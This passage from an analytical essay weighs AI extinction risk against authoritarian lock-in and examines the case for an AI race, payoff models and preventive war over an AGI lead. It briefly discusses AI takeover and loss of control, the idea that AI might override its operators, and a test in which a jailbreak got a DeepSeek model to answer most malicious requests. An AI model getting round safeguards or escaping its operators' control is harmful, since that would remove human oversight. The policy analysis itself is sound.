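| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Bensinger's survey, 2021 | The future loses much of its value because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Open | 30% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
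| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | Open, or 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Tegmark, 2025 | A race to AGI ends with humanity losing control | Open | More than 90% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Caplan on Econlib, 2008 | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
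| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Someone gains a decisive advantage and entrenches their rule | About 100 years | 0.3% |

The estimates in the last column describe different events, so they don't show that misalignment is far more likely than dictatorship. Hubinger counts only the death of everyone. Ord's figure, which *Lock-in* also cites, includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential. *Lock-in* gives a range of 15 to 40 percent for lock-in, at least 50 times the 80,000 Hours figure, but this range seems to include the lock-in of values people build into AI systems as well as rule by dictators.

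The estimates also cover different periods, since Caplan's 5 percent is spread over a thousand years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.05 percent per decade, and Hubinger's 10 percent would be about 200 times as large, not twice. Over a century, Caplan's risk would be about 0.5 percent, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. But the risk is probably not even, because if AI is what makes permanent tyranny possible, much of the danger may come within a few decades of AGI.

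Each estimate also depends on assumptions about what people will do. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from TMTPost's account. The overall risk is lower than the figure if the figure assumes poor safeguards, but if it already allows for the safeguards Hubinger expects, the risk without them is higher. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects people to make a big effort to stop a would-be dictator.

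Caplan's 5 percent estimate depends heavily on such assumptions. 80,000 Hours reports that he would lower it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He saw world government as the main danger, and warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might be used to justify creating one. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down and China didn't.

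Far fewer people have estimated the risk of dictatorship. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works only on stable totalitarianism, and small changes in its guesses greatly change its own estimate. Stephen Clare gave a 10 percent chance that AI provides a decisive edge, a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state gets it first or that the first state becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the state makes its rule permanent. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 33,000, a hundredth of the 80,000 Hours figure. One reader thought this far too low. Clare's first two guesses alone give a 0.3 percent chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, and such a regime would be terrible even if it eventually fell.

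*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects to publishing such numbers at all. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one, yet when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10 percent, the public takes it as an expert estimate. Caplan admitted that his own figure involved guesswork. But governments have to act on some view of the risks, and a government that refuses to state probabilities will still make assumptions about them.

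A government deciding whether to pause for two years would want to know the chance of each catastrophe with and without the pause, but none of the estimates in the table gives both.

### What each position implies about severity

Few of these writers give a number for how bad dictatorship is compared with extinction, but their arguments imply rough limits on *d*.

| Position | Implied value of *d* |
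|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2021 ranking | Usually below 1 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Possibly well below 1 |
| Survivors can recover | Below 1 unless the suffering is extreme, and close to 0 if the regime falls early in a long and good future |
| Bostrom's and Ord's definitions | Near 1 if the regime destroys almost all of the future's value, otherwise not fixed |
| 80,000 Hours on stable totalitarianism | 1 or more |
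| Althaus and Baumann on a sadistic immortal dictator | Above 1, possibly far above |

Davidson and Hubinger don't fit in the table because they compare human takeover with AI takeover, which might not kill everyone. Suppose AI takeover would destroy 60 percent of the future's value and human takeover 70 percent. Human takeover would be worse, as Davidson suspects, but extinction would destroy all of the future's value, so *d* would be only 0.7. Someone can therefore agree with Davidson and still think extinction is worse than dictatorship.

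Caplan doesn't compare dictatorship with extinction either. A thousand-year tyranny followed by a million good years would take up about a thousandth of the time. Someone who weights every century equally might set *d* near 0.001, unless the tyranny was bad enough to outweigh the good centuries after it. But people who care mainly about those alive today and their grandchildren would see little difference between that regime and a permanent one.

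These values matter only in combination with how much restraint changes the probability of each outcome. Suppose restraint lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and doubles the risk of lock-in from the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.3% to 0.6%. Racing is then better only if lock-in is more than about 3.3 times as bad as extinction, and few of these writers would say that of an ordinary dictatorship. But if restraint lowered extinction risk by the same amount and added 5 points of lock-in risk, racing would be better whenever lock-in was more than a fifth as bad as extinction. An advocate of racing who relies on the larger figure has to explain why a rival that gets ahead would so often rule the world, and why its rule would last.

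## The proposal that democracies race to keep a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to explain how a rival's lead could end in world domination. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a lead in AI with the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

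Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

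### A margin to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the lead for safety as well as military strength. He thinks developers may have to delay for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could delay that long and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, and he expects that it would not delay.

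He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. It is the best argument for moving fast to avoid catastrophe, because it appeals even to people who fear misalignment more than they fear China.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had cut to zero, the first to rebuild could have threatened the other. He thinks AI restraint would be like cutting to zero, since a few months of secret work might be decisive. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

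A few months later, Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper hand.

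It would be hard to persuade Chinese leaders to accept this, since they remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei also hopes that AI which dictators can't censor will help dissidents weaken repressive governments. If Chinese leaders expected this to happen, they would have little reason to trust Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

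Amodei's company, Anthropic, updated the argument in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. The scenarios differ in whether the US government acts in 2026 to protect its advantage in computing power.

| | The US tightens its controls | The US leaves the gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, and falling further back | A few months behind |
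| Chips | Chinese labs struggle to get American chips | Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent them |
| World market | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | Democracies secure their networks | Chinese hackers get further into vital infrastructure |
| Influence | Democracies set the rules and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape the rules |

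If American labs made a major advance in 2028 under the first scenario, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030.

China does not conquer the world in either scenario. Even in the bad one, its models are slightly behind, though it puts them to use faster. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. These modest claims make the paper easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's chapter but weaker as an argument about catastrophe, because a stronger and more repressive China would be bad for a great many people but would not be a permanent world dictatorship.

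The paper treats computing power as the bottleneck. Anthropic accepts that China has talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but says Chinese labs lack the chips to train and run the best models. It expects this disadvantage to grow because labs with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their better models then help build the next ones.

According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The gap between the two countries' labs is smaller than this, because Chinese companies also use American chips that they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. Another study suggests that if the United States cut off that access, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

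In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would. Those limits might not hold China back, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He worried most about theft, because a spy could pass on the key algorithms in an hour-long phone call.

So far the evidence supports Anthropic's view on chips. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, says that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with American models may be widening. But Aschenbrenner's worry about theft remains, because export controls don't stop a spy from copying a model.

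Anthropic asks governments for three things:

- tighter controls on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of foreign data centres and on chipmaking equipment;
- action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's, including a law that makes clear it is illegal;
- support for exports of American AI.

None of this requires American labs to work faster. A government could block China's access to chips and still slow development at home. The two policies would work well together, since slowing a rival would help offset the lead lost through caution. Anthropic says a large lead would ease the pressure to release models without proper safety checks, but it does not say how much of that lead developers should give up.

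### The interests of the people making the argument

These policies would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from imitation and helping it sell abroad. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that some American companies already use Chinese models because they cost about 5 percent as much.

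Other advocates have had money at stake. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against rules on copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

A company can profit from a true claim, but findings from people outside the AI companies are worth checking, especially on how China uses the technology.

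### What China does with AI now

Much of the public evidence about the Chinese military comes from its own purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to choose targets, forecast political unrest, track undersea objects and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once.

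The notices show what the PLA wanted but not what it received or used. Most were for small projects, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues could not include classified programmes, which may be further along.

Anthropic claims that DeepSeek's models already coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles for the PLA. Remler considers Chinese AI a serious threat but describes less advanced use. He cites patents in which Beihang University, a PLA research partner, uses DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions, and he says Chinese AI may not yet be enabling battlefield weapons. The evidence on hacking is more direct, though it involves American AI. Anthropic caught a group, probably Chinese, using Anthropic's own system to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign.

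Repression is better documented. In Xinjiang, home of the Uyghur minority, security agencies have combined facial recognition with biometric records and surveillance of communications. Probasco and colleagues write that most, if not all, large Chinese cities are full of cameras that can recognise people by their face or walk. In some of its notices, the PLA asked for tools to scan social media posts, but the researchers could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians.

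It is fairly safe to infer that better AI would make all this cheaper and more thorough. It is harder to say whether Chinese AI would spread dictatorship to other countries. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, quotes two scholars of internet governance who doubt that Chinese infrastructure makes a government more repressive unless it has already embraced authoritarianism. Both claims could be true, since the technology can help existing dictators without turning other governments into dictatorships.

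### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

The prospect of military dominance is the reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it also creates a dilemma over secrecy. If China can spy on an American project, it can copy the work and erase the lead. If it can't, it may attack before the project succeeds. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for the Americans to spare any time for safety.

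Aschenbrenner also expects a strong temptation to strike first, and his offer of a deal is partly meant to remove it. But he would make the offer once an American victory was clear, when China would have little time left to act and no way to punish the United States for breaking its word later.

He argues that the lead itself protects against losing control, because a country two years ahead can stop when its systems become dangerous. For this to work, the country has to notice the danger in time and be able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests, and learning that a system has failed one is useless if nobody can halt the project. They think racing weakens the ability to halt. Racing also leaves less time for study. If it doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable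 one replaces it.

People who favour speed reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that technical research addresses only some of the danger. Even perfectly obedient AI could help a tyrant seize power or frighten a rival into war. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society broke down, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had no real control. Dealing with these risks takes laws, treaties and institutional changes, and advances in computing do not speed up legislative debate.

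An AI that could overpower China could also threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman suggest that to prevent this, the system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But deciding on those principles would take open debate, and a race encourages secrecy. Aschenbrenner's main answer is the hope that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution.

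The physicist Max Tegmark, another critic, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences.

### What the payoffs show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to show that racing is not in a country's own interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then reduce the payoffs to allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about how much the winner would gain. A state now gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

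Those numbers support their case less than they seem to. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, as long as the state's choice doesn't affect its rival's.

The argument for restraint has to rest on how it affects the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. In the extreme case, where the rival always copies the first country, restraint leads to an outcome worth 3 and racing to one worth 1. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

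In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman prefer, a side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They argue that an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect. Whether it could depends partly on the size of the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back.

- Expected payoff from holding back: 10*p*
- Expected payoff from racing: 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*

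Holding back is better when *p*, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If shared restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above one half, and inspectors would have a much harder job. Aschenbrenner would reject both versions because he thinks winning alone is worth more than shared restraint, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

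### Ding on the two-year window

Ding objects to the idea that the next two years will decide everything. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard the whole time that AGI is two years away. In January 2025 Amodei predicted transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 his company was writing about 2028. Amodei's prediction could still prove right, since 2027 has not yet begun.

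Ding's point about adoption is stronger. He has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic says a government could field new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software with no hand-written code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and he expects an army to find the adjustment much harder. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, because its businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate.

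If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a two-year lead in 2028 matters much less, and the side effects of export controls matter more. At Brookings, the China researcher Kyle Chan said the controls are slowing Chinese labs now but giving China a reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still has not caught up.

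A reader rightly objected in a comment on Ding's article that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign the factories that adopted it, AI may do much of the work of its own adoption. Aschenbrenner is also writing about superintelligence, which could differ from earlier technologies more than they differed from one another. Even so, armies would have to build hardware, test it and train people to use it, so "weeks" seems optimistic for anything beyond software.

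Ding also thinks Anthropic offers a false choice, because China could keep pace in AI without authoritarianism triumphing worldwide. He isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. When each team in the model knows only its own progress, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones.

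Anthropic has evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a good reason to want the more careful developers in the lead, but it gives little indication of whether they would slow down once they were there.

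### Is China racing for AGI?

The argument for speed is much weaker if China is not trying to build AGI first. Aschenbrenner expected an extraordinary Chinese effort once the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, and thought the United States should plan for one. Two years later, Chan told Brookings that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders take AI very seriously, he said, but mostly want to use it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chinese policy documents fit this description. The government's 2025 AI Plus initiative, now part of the national five-year plan, promotes the use of AI across the economy and the state.

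Remler thinks this picture "overstates reality". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, presents his company as a research lab dedicated to AGI, and Moonshot and Zhipu have similar ambitions.

Chan and Remler may both be right, because one mainly describes the government and the other the companies. A Chinese company could reach AGI without a national crash programme, and the party could then take control of it. Chinese law already requires companies to help the intelligence services. But companies short of chips are a less urgent threat than a state that has put its full resources into the project, and that leaves more time for caution.

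Nobody can rule out a secret programme. Katzke and Futerman think one would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no AGI race in 2025, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and many leading models were open for anyone to download. The evidence from open models has weakened since then, as Anthropic says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private.

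American talk of a race could change Chinese policy. Edelman told Brookings that people in both countries use the idea of a race to advance other goals, and he wondered whether American restrictions had strengthened the nationalists in Beijing. If they did, the United States may have helped make China a rival.

### What the proposal assumes

People who want to race for a lead must assume that democracies can keep it. Anthropic says that American models are only months ahead and that Chinese labs have stayed close through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. For a lead of 12 to 24 months, the government would have to close all these routes while spies and engineers looked for new ones.

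The proposal also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. A company two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of the next American company, and Chan describes a race among the American labs to reach AGI first. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals. The government would have to make them all slow down together, and talk of a race with China makes that kind of rule harder to pass.

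Finally, the leader has to stay democratic. Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm the United States under its present leadership. He proposes a coalition, which might restrain any one member, but in Anthropic's favourable scenario every leading lab is American, so the allies would have little power to stop an American government that abused its position.

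The invented example from earlier shows how much these assumptions matter. Racing carried a 20 percent risk of extinction and a 5 percent risk of authoritarian lock-in, while restraint carried risks of 12 and 15 percent. Suppose a country that kept its lead and used it to work on safety would cut the extinction risk from racing to 14 percent. As before, *d* is how bad lock-in is compared with extinction.

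| Illustrative case | Extinction risk from racing | Lock-in risk from racing | Racing is better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country never spends its lead on safety | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
| It certainly holds the lead and spends it | 14% | 5% | 0.2 |
| There is an even chance that it does | 17% | 5% | 0.5 |
| The same, with a 5-point risk that the leader becomes a lasting dictatorship | 17% | 10% | 1 |

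Someone who trusts the leader completely should race even if lock-in is only a quarter as bad as extinction. But someone who sees only an even chance that the leader will keep its lead and use it, plus a small risk of dictatorship at home, should race only if lock-in is worse than extinction. Advocates could make the plan more credible by saying in advance which test results would make the leader stop, for how long, and who would have the power to enforce the stop.

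## Preventive war over an approaching AGI lead

If one country is about to gain a large lead in AI, a rival may attack before it becomes too weak to resist. Strategists call this a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an assault that seems imminent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed offer of non-interference is meant to avert a preventive attack, but China would have to trust a promise from a country that no longer had much need to keep it.

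### Why a rising power's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because leaders bluff about their strength. But he also showed that two states that know everything about each other can still go to war, because nobody can force a state to keep its promises.

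A rising state may sincerely promise its rival a generous share forever, but once it is stronger, it can get more by threatening war. The rival knows this from the start, so it may fight while its chances are still good, even though both would have done better under the promised settlement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently unrelated explanations of war to the same cause, a shift in power so large and fast that the rising side can't compensate its rival.

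A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Each year two states divide something worth 1. The rising state makes an offer, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The model needs four quantities:

- *p*, the declining state's chance of winning a war this year;
- *D*, the amount by which that chance falls next year if there is no war (it has nothing to do with the *d* of earlier sections);
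- *c*, what a war costs the declining state per year, on the same scale;
- *δ*, the value it puts on next year's benefits compared with this year's.

If the declining state accepts an offer, it can get at most 1 this year, because the rising state has nothing more to give. From next year the rising state will offer only what its weaker rival could expect from fighting, which is *p* − *D* − *c* a year. Adding up all the years gives:

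- Fighting now: (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*)
- Accepting the best possible offer: 1 + *δ*(*p* − *D* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*)

The declining state gains more by fighting, and so attacks, when *δD* > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p* + *c*), that is, when its future losses outweigh the most that the rising state can concede this year to make up for them.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.9. Fighting is then worth 0.3 a year, or 3 in total. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 7 percentage points, accepting is worth up to 3.07 and there is no war. If it will fall by 8 points, accepting is worth at most 2.98 and the declining state attacks.

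| Illustrative case | *p* | *c* | *δ* | Fall that leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | More than 7.8 points |
| A costlier war | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | More than 8.9 points |
| A ruinous war | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | None |
| A less patient government | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | More than 17.5 points |
| A declining state that is still much stronger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | More than 3.3 points |

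In the ruinous war, *c* exceeds *p*, so the expected payoff from fighting is negative. No shift in power makes fighting better than peace, because in this model even a helpless state at peace can lose no more than its whole share. Nuclear deterrence rests on the same logic, since an attacker would lose more from retaliation than it could hope to win.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In the original example, a fall of 24 points in one year leads to war, but the same fall spread evenly over four years does not. In the first year, the rising state still has to offer 84 percent of what is in dispute to keep the peace, compared with 30 percent if power were not shifting. A leading country might be able to avoid war with such a large concession but refuse to make it.

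A declining state may attack even if it isn't sure that the shift is coming. If it expects either no change or a fall of 30 points, it attacks once it puts the chance of the fall at slightly more than one in four. The length of the weakness also matters. If the state expected to recover after two years, without a war over the recovery, even a complete loss of power in the meantime would not make it attack.

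### Reassuring a frightened rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways around the commitment problem. They call using AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and a policy of not doing so "restraint". Elsewhere in this discussion, restraint means slowing AI down.

A public promise might not bind the United States, even though breaking it would damage the government's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that dominated them.

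Spending money to show good faith works even less well. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does, because it gets to dominate everyone afterwards, so it would pay any price that a peaceful government would.

Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word. The assets would have to be worth more than world domination. Another option is to build AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would then need to check how every powerful American system behaves and confirm that there are no secret ones. Even a system that refused such requests might help invent a weapon or build a successor that would comply with them.

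A promise can also fail because governments change. Patell and Guest show that a rival will attack if the chance of a peaceful government turning aggressive is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would be a fifth as bad as being trampled, a chance above 20 percent is enough. A rival might easily think that an American election carried that much risk.

This result exposes a weakness in the simple model, in which the worst outcome of peace is ending up with nothing. A government that expects a dominant rival to destroy it may see peace as worse than a terrible war, which would make nuclear deterrence less reliable.

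Complete certainty would be unusual, though. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to dominate other countries. If the rival gave the first a 50 percent chance, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent, below the 20 percent in the example. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance would only have to last until the balance of power changed again.

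### RAND's framework for preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash (2025) at the research organisation RAND, identifies what makes leaders more likely to order such an attack. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from a later version of the paper.

1. The expected shift in power: how large and fast it will be, and how long it will last.
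2. Effectiveness: whether cyberattacks, air strikes or other measures would really stop the rival's progress.
3. Cost: what the attacker would lose, including through retaliation and escalation.
4. The prospect of conflict anyway: whether leaders think the rival will attack them, or make intolerable demands, once it is stronger.

The first three roughly correspond to parts of the simple model. The fourth concerns the model's assumption that a stronger state always presses its advantage. A government that trusts its neighbour not to do so need not be alarmed when that neighbour grows stronger.

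The RAND researchers found the danger greater when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and greatest when they also expect rapid change and think whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up, so attacking makes less sense.

The cost and effectiveness of a preventive attack depend partly on how countries build their AI. One huge data centre is an easier target than many smaller ones, so the researchers recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities. Katzke and Futerman observe that a project centralised for secrecy would be easier to cripple with one attack.

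The researchers examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A possible reason, based on the last row of the table, is that a state that already has AGI may be strong enough to win without much damage to itself, so a much smaller loss of power gives it a motive to fight.

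The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it, although Bertrand Russell wanted the country to threaten war. At first it had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have retaliated by overrunning Western Europe. A monopoly on AGI would be more tempting if it removed the danger of such retaliation.

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND count preventive war among the six. They think leaders usually try to manage crises, and that nuclear deterrence and human oversight will continue to restrain them. According to another paper, which RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarises, uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to strike because they fear the worst,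 or to hold back because they can't tell how serious or close the danger is.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter a great deal. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes that explaining the power of AGI to policymakers could make war more likely. He writes that most people would call it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed, but he doesn't think that settles the question. According to Rendall and colleagues, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

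### How much would being first help in a war?

The case for attacking is weaker if an AGI lead would not decide a war. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House, that the advantages of reaching AGI first are smaller than people think.

An AGI could plan better than human generals, but its enemies would adapt and try to be unpredictable. When Germany conquered France in 1940, its plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might identify the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. A newly deployed system might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

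Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Any weapon that gives one army a clear advantage becomes the enemy's main target. An army that fights with AI still has to replace what it loses, so its factories may limit it more than its intelligence does. Well-supplied defenders with advanced AI might even become harder to defeat.

Weisiger also doubts that military victory would bring political control. The United States had overwhelming force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. An occupied population that suspected AI propaganda might resist harder.

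The nuclear argument is the most important here because it concerns a rival's ability to defend its survival. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise predicts that even an early superintelligence would have trouble neutralising nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and responded.

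These arguments are convincing for AI that improves existing armies, but less so for a superintelligence, since they draw on what human commanders have managed to do. Weisiger's examples from Ukraine also involve two sides that can copy each other's innovations within months. A country whose AI compressed decades of research into a few years might not give its rival time to copy its advances.

Leaders may act on fear even if Fearon and Weisiger are right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. Misjudgement is likely because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles or planes. Each side might think it would win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

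### The record of preventive strikes

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that China would soon have an atomic bomb. His envoy in Moscow tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the programme or at least tolerate an American attack, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. The US military studied air strikes. In 1964, a State Department analysis concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

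The expected loss of power was small, and a war with China could have been very damaging. China's bomb did not lead to the disaster Kennedy feared, although nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. The Iraqi government then started a larger and more secret effort to build a weapon. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb but forced his scientists onto a slower technical path. Iraq still had no bomb when war and inspections ended the programme in 1991.

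In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and military leaders, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. American officials' estimates of how long the attacks had delayed the programme ranged from months to about two years. Inspectors lost track of much of Iran's highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

The following month, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The attacks show that a government at war may treat commercial data centres as targets, and that air defences may not protect them. They don't show that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI, because this war was already under way.

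An attack on an AI programme might cause a shorter delay than an attack on a nuclear programme. Bombs can destroy chips, which are scarce, but the researchers may survive, and so may copies of the models stored elsewhere. The victim might also hide its next project and put more money into it, as Iraq did.

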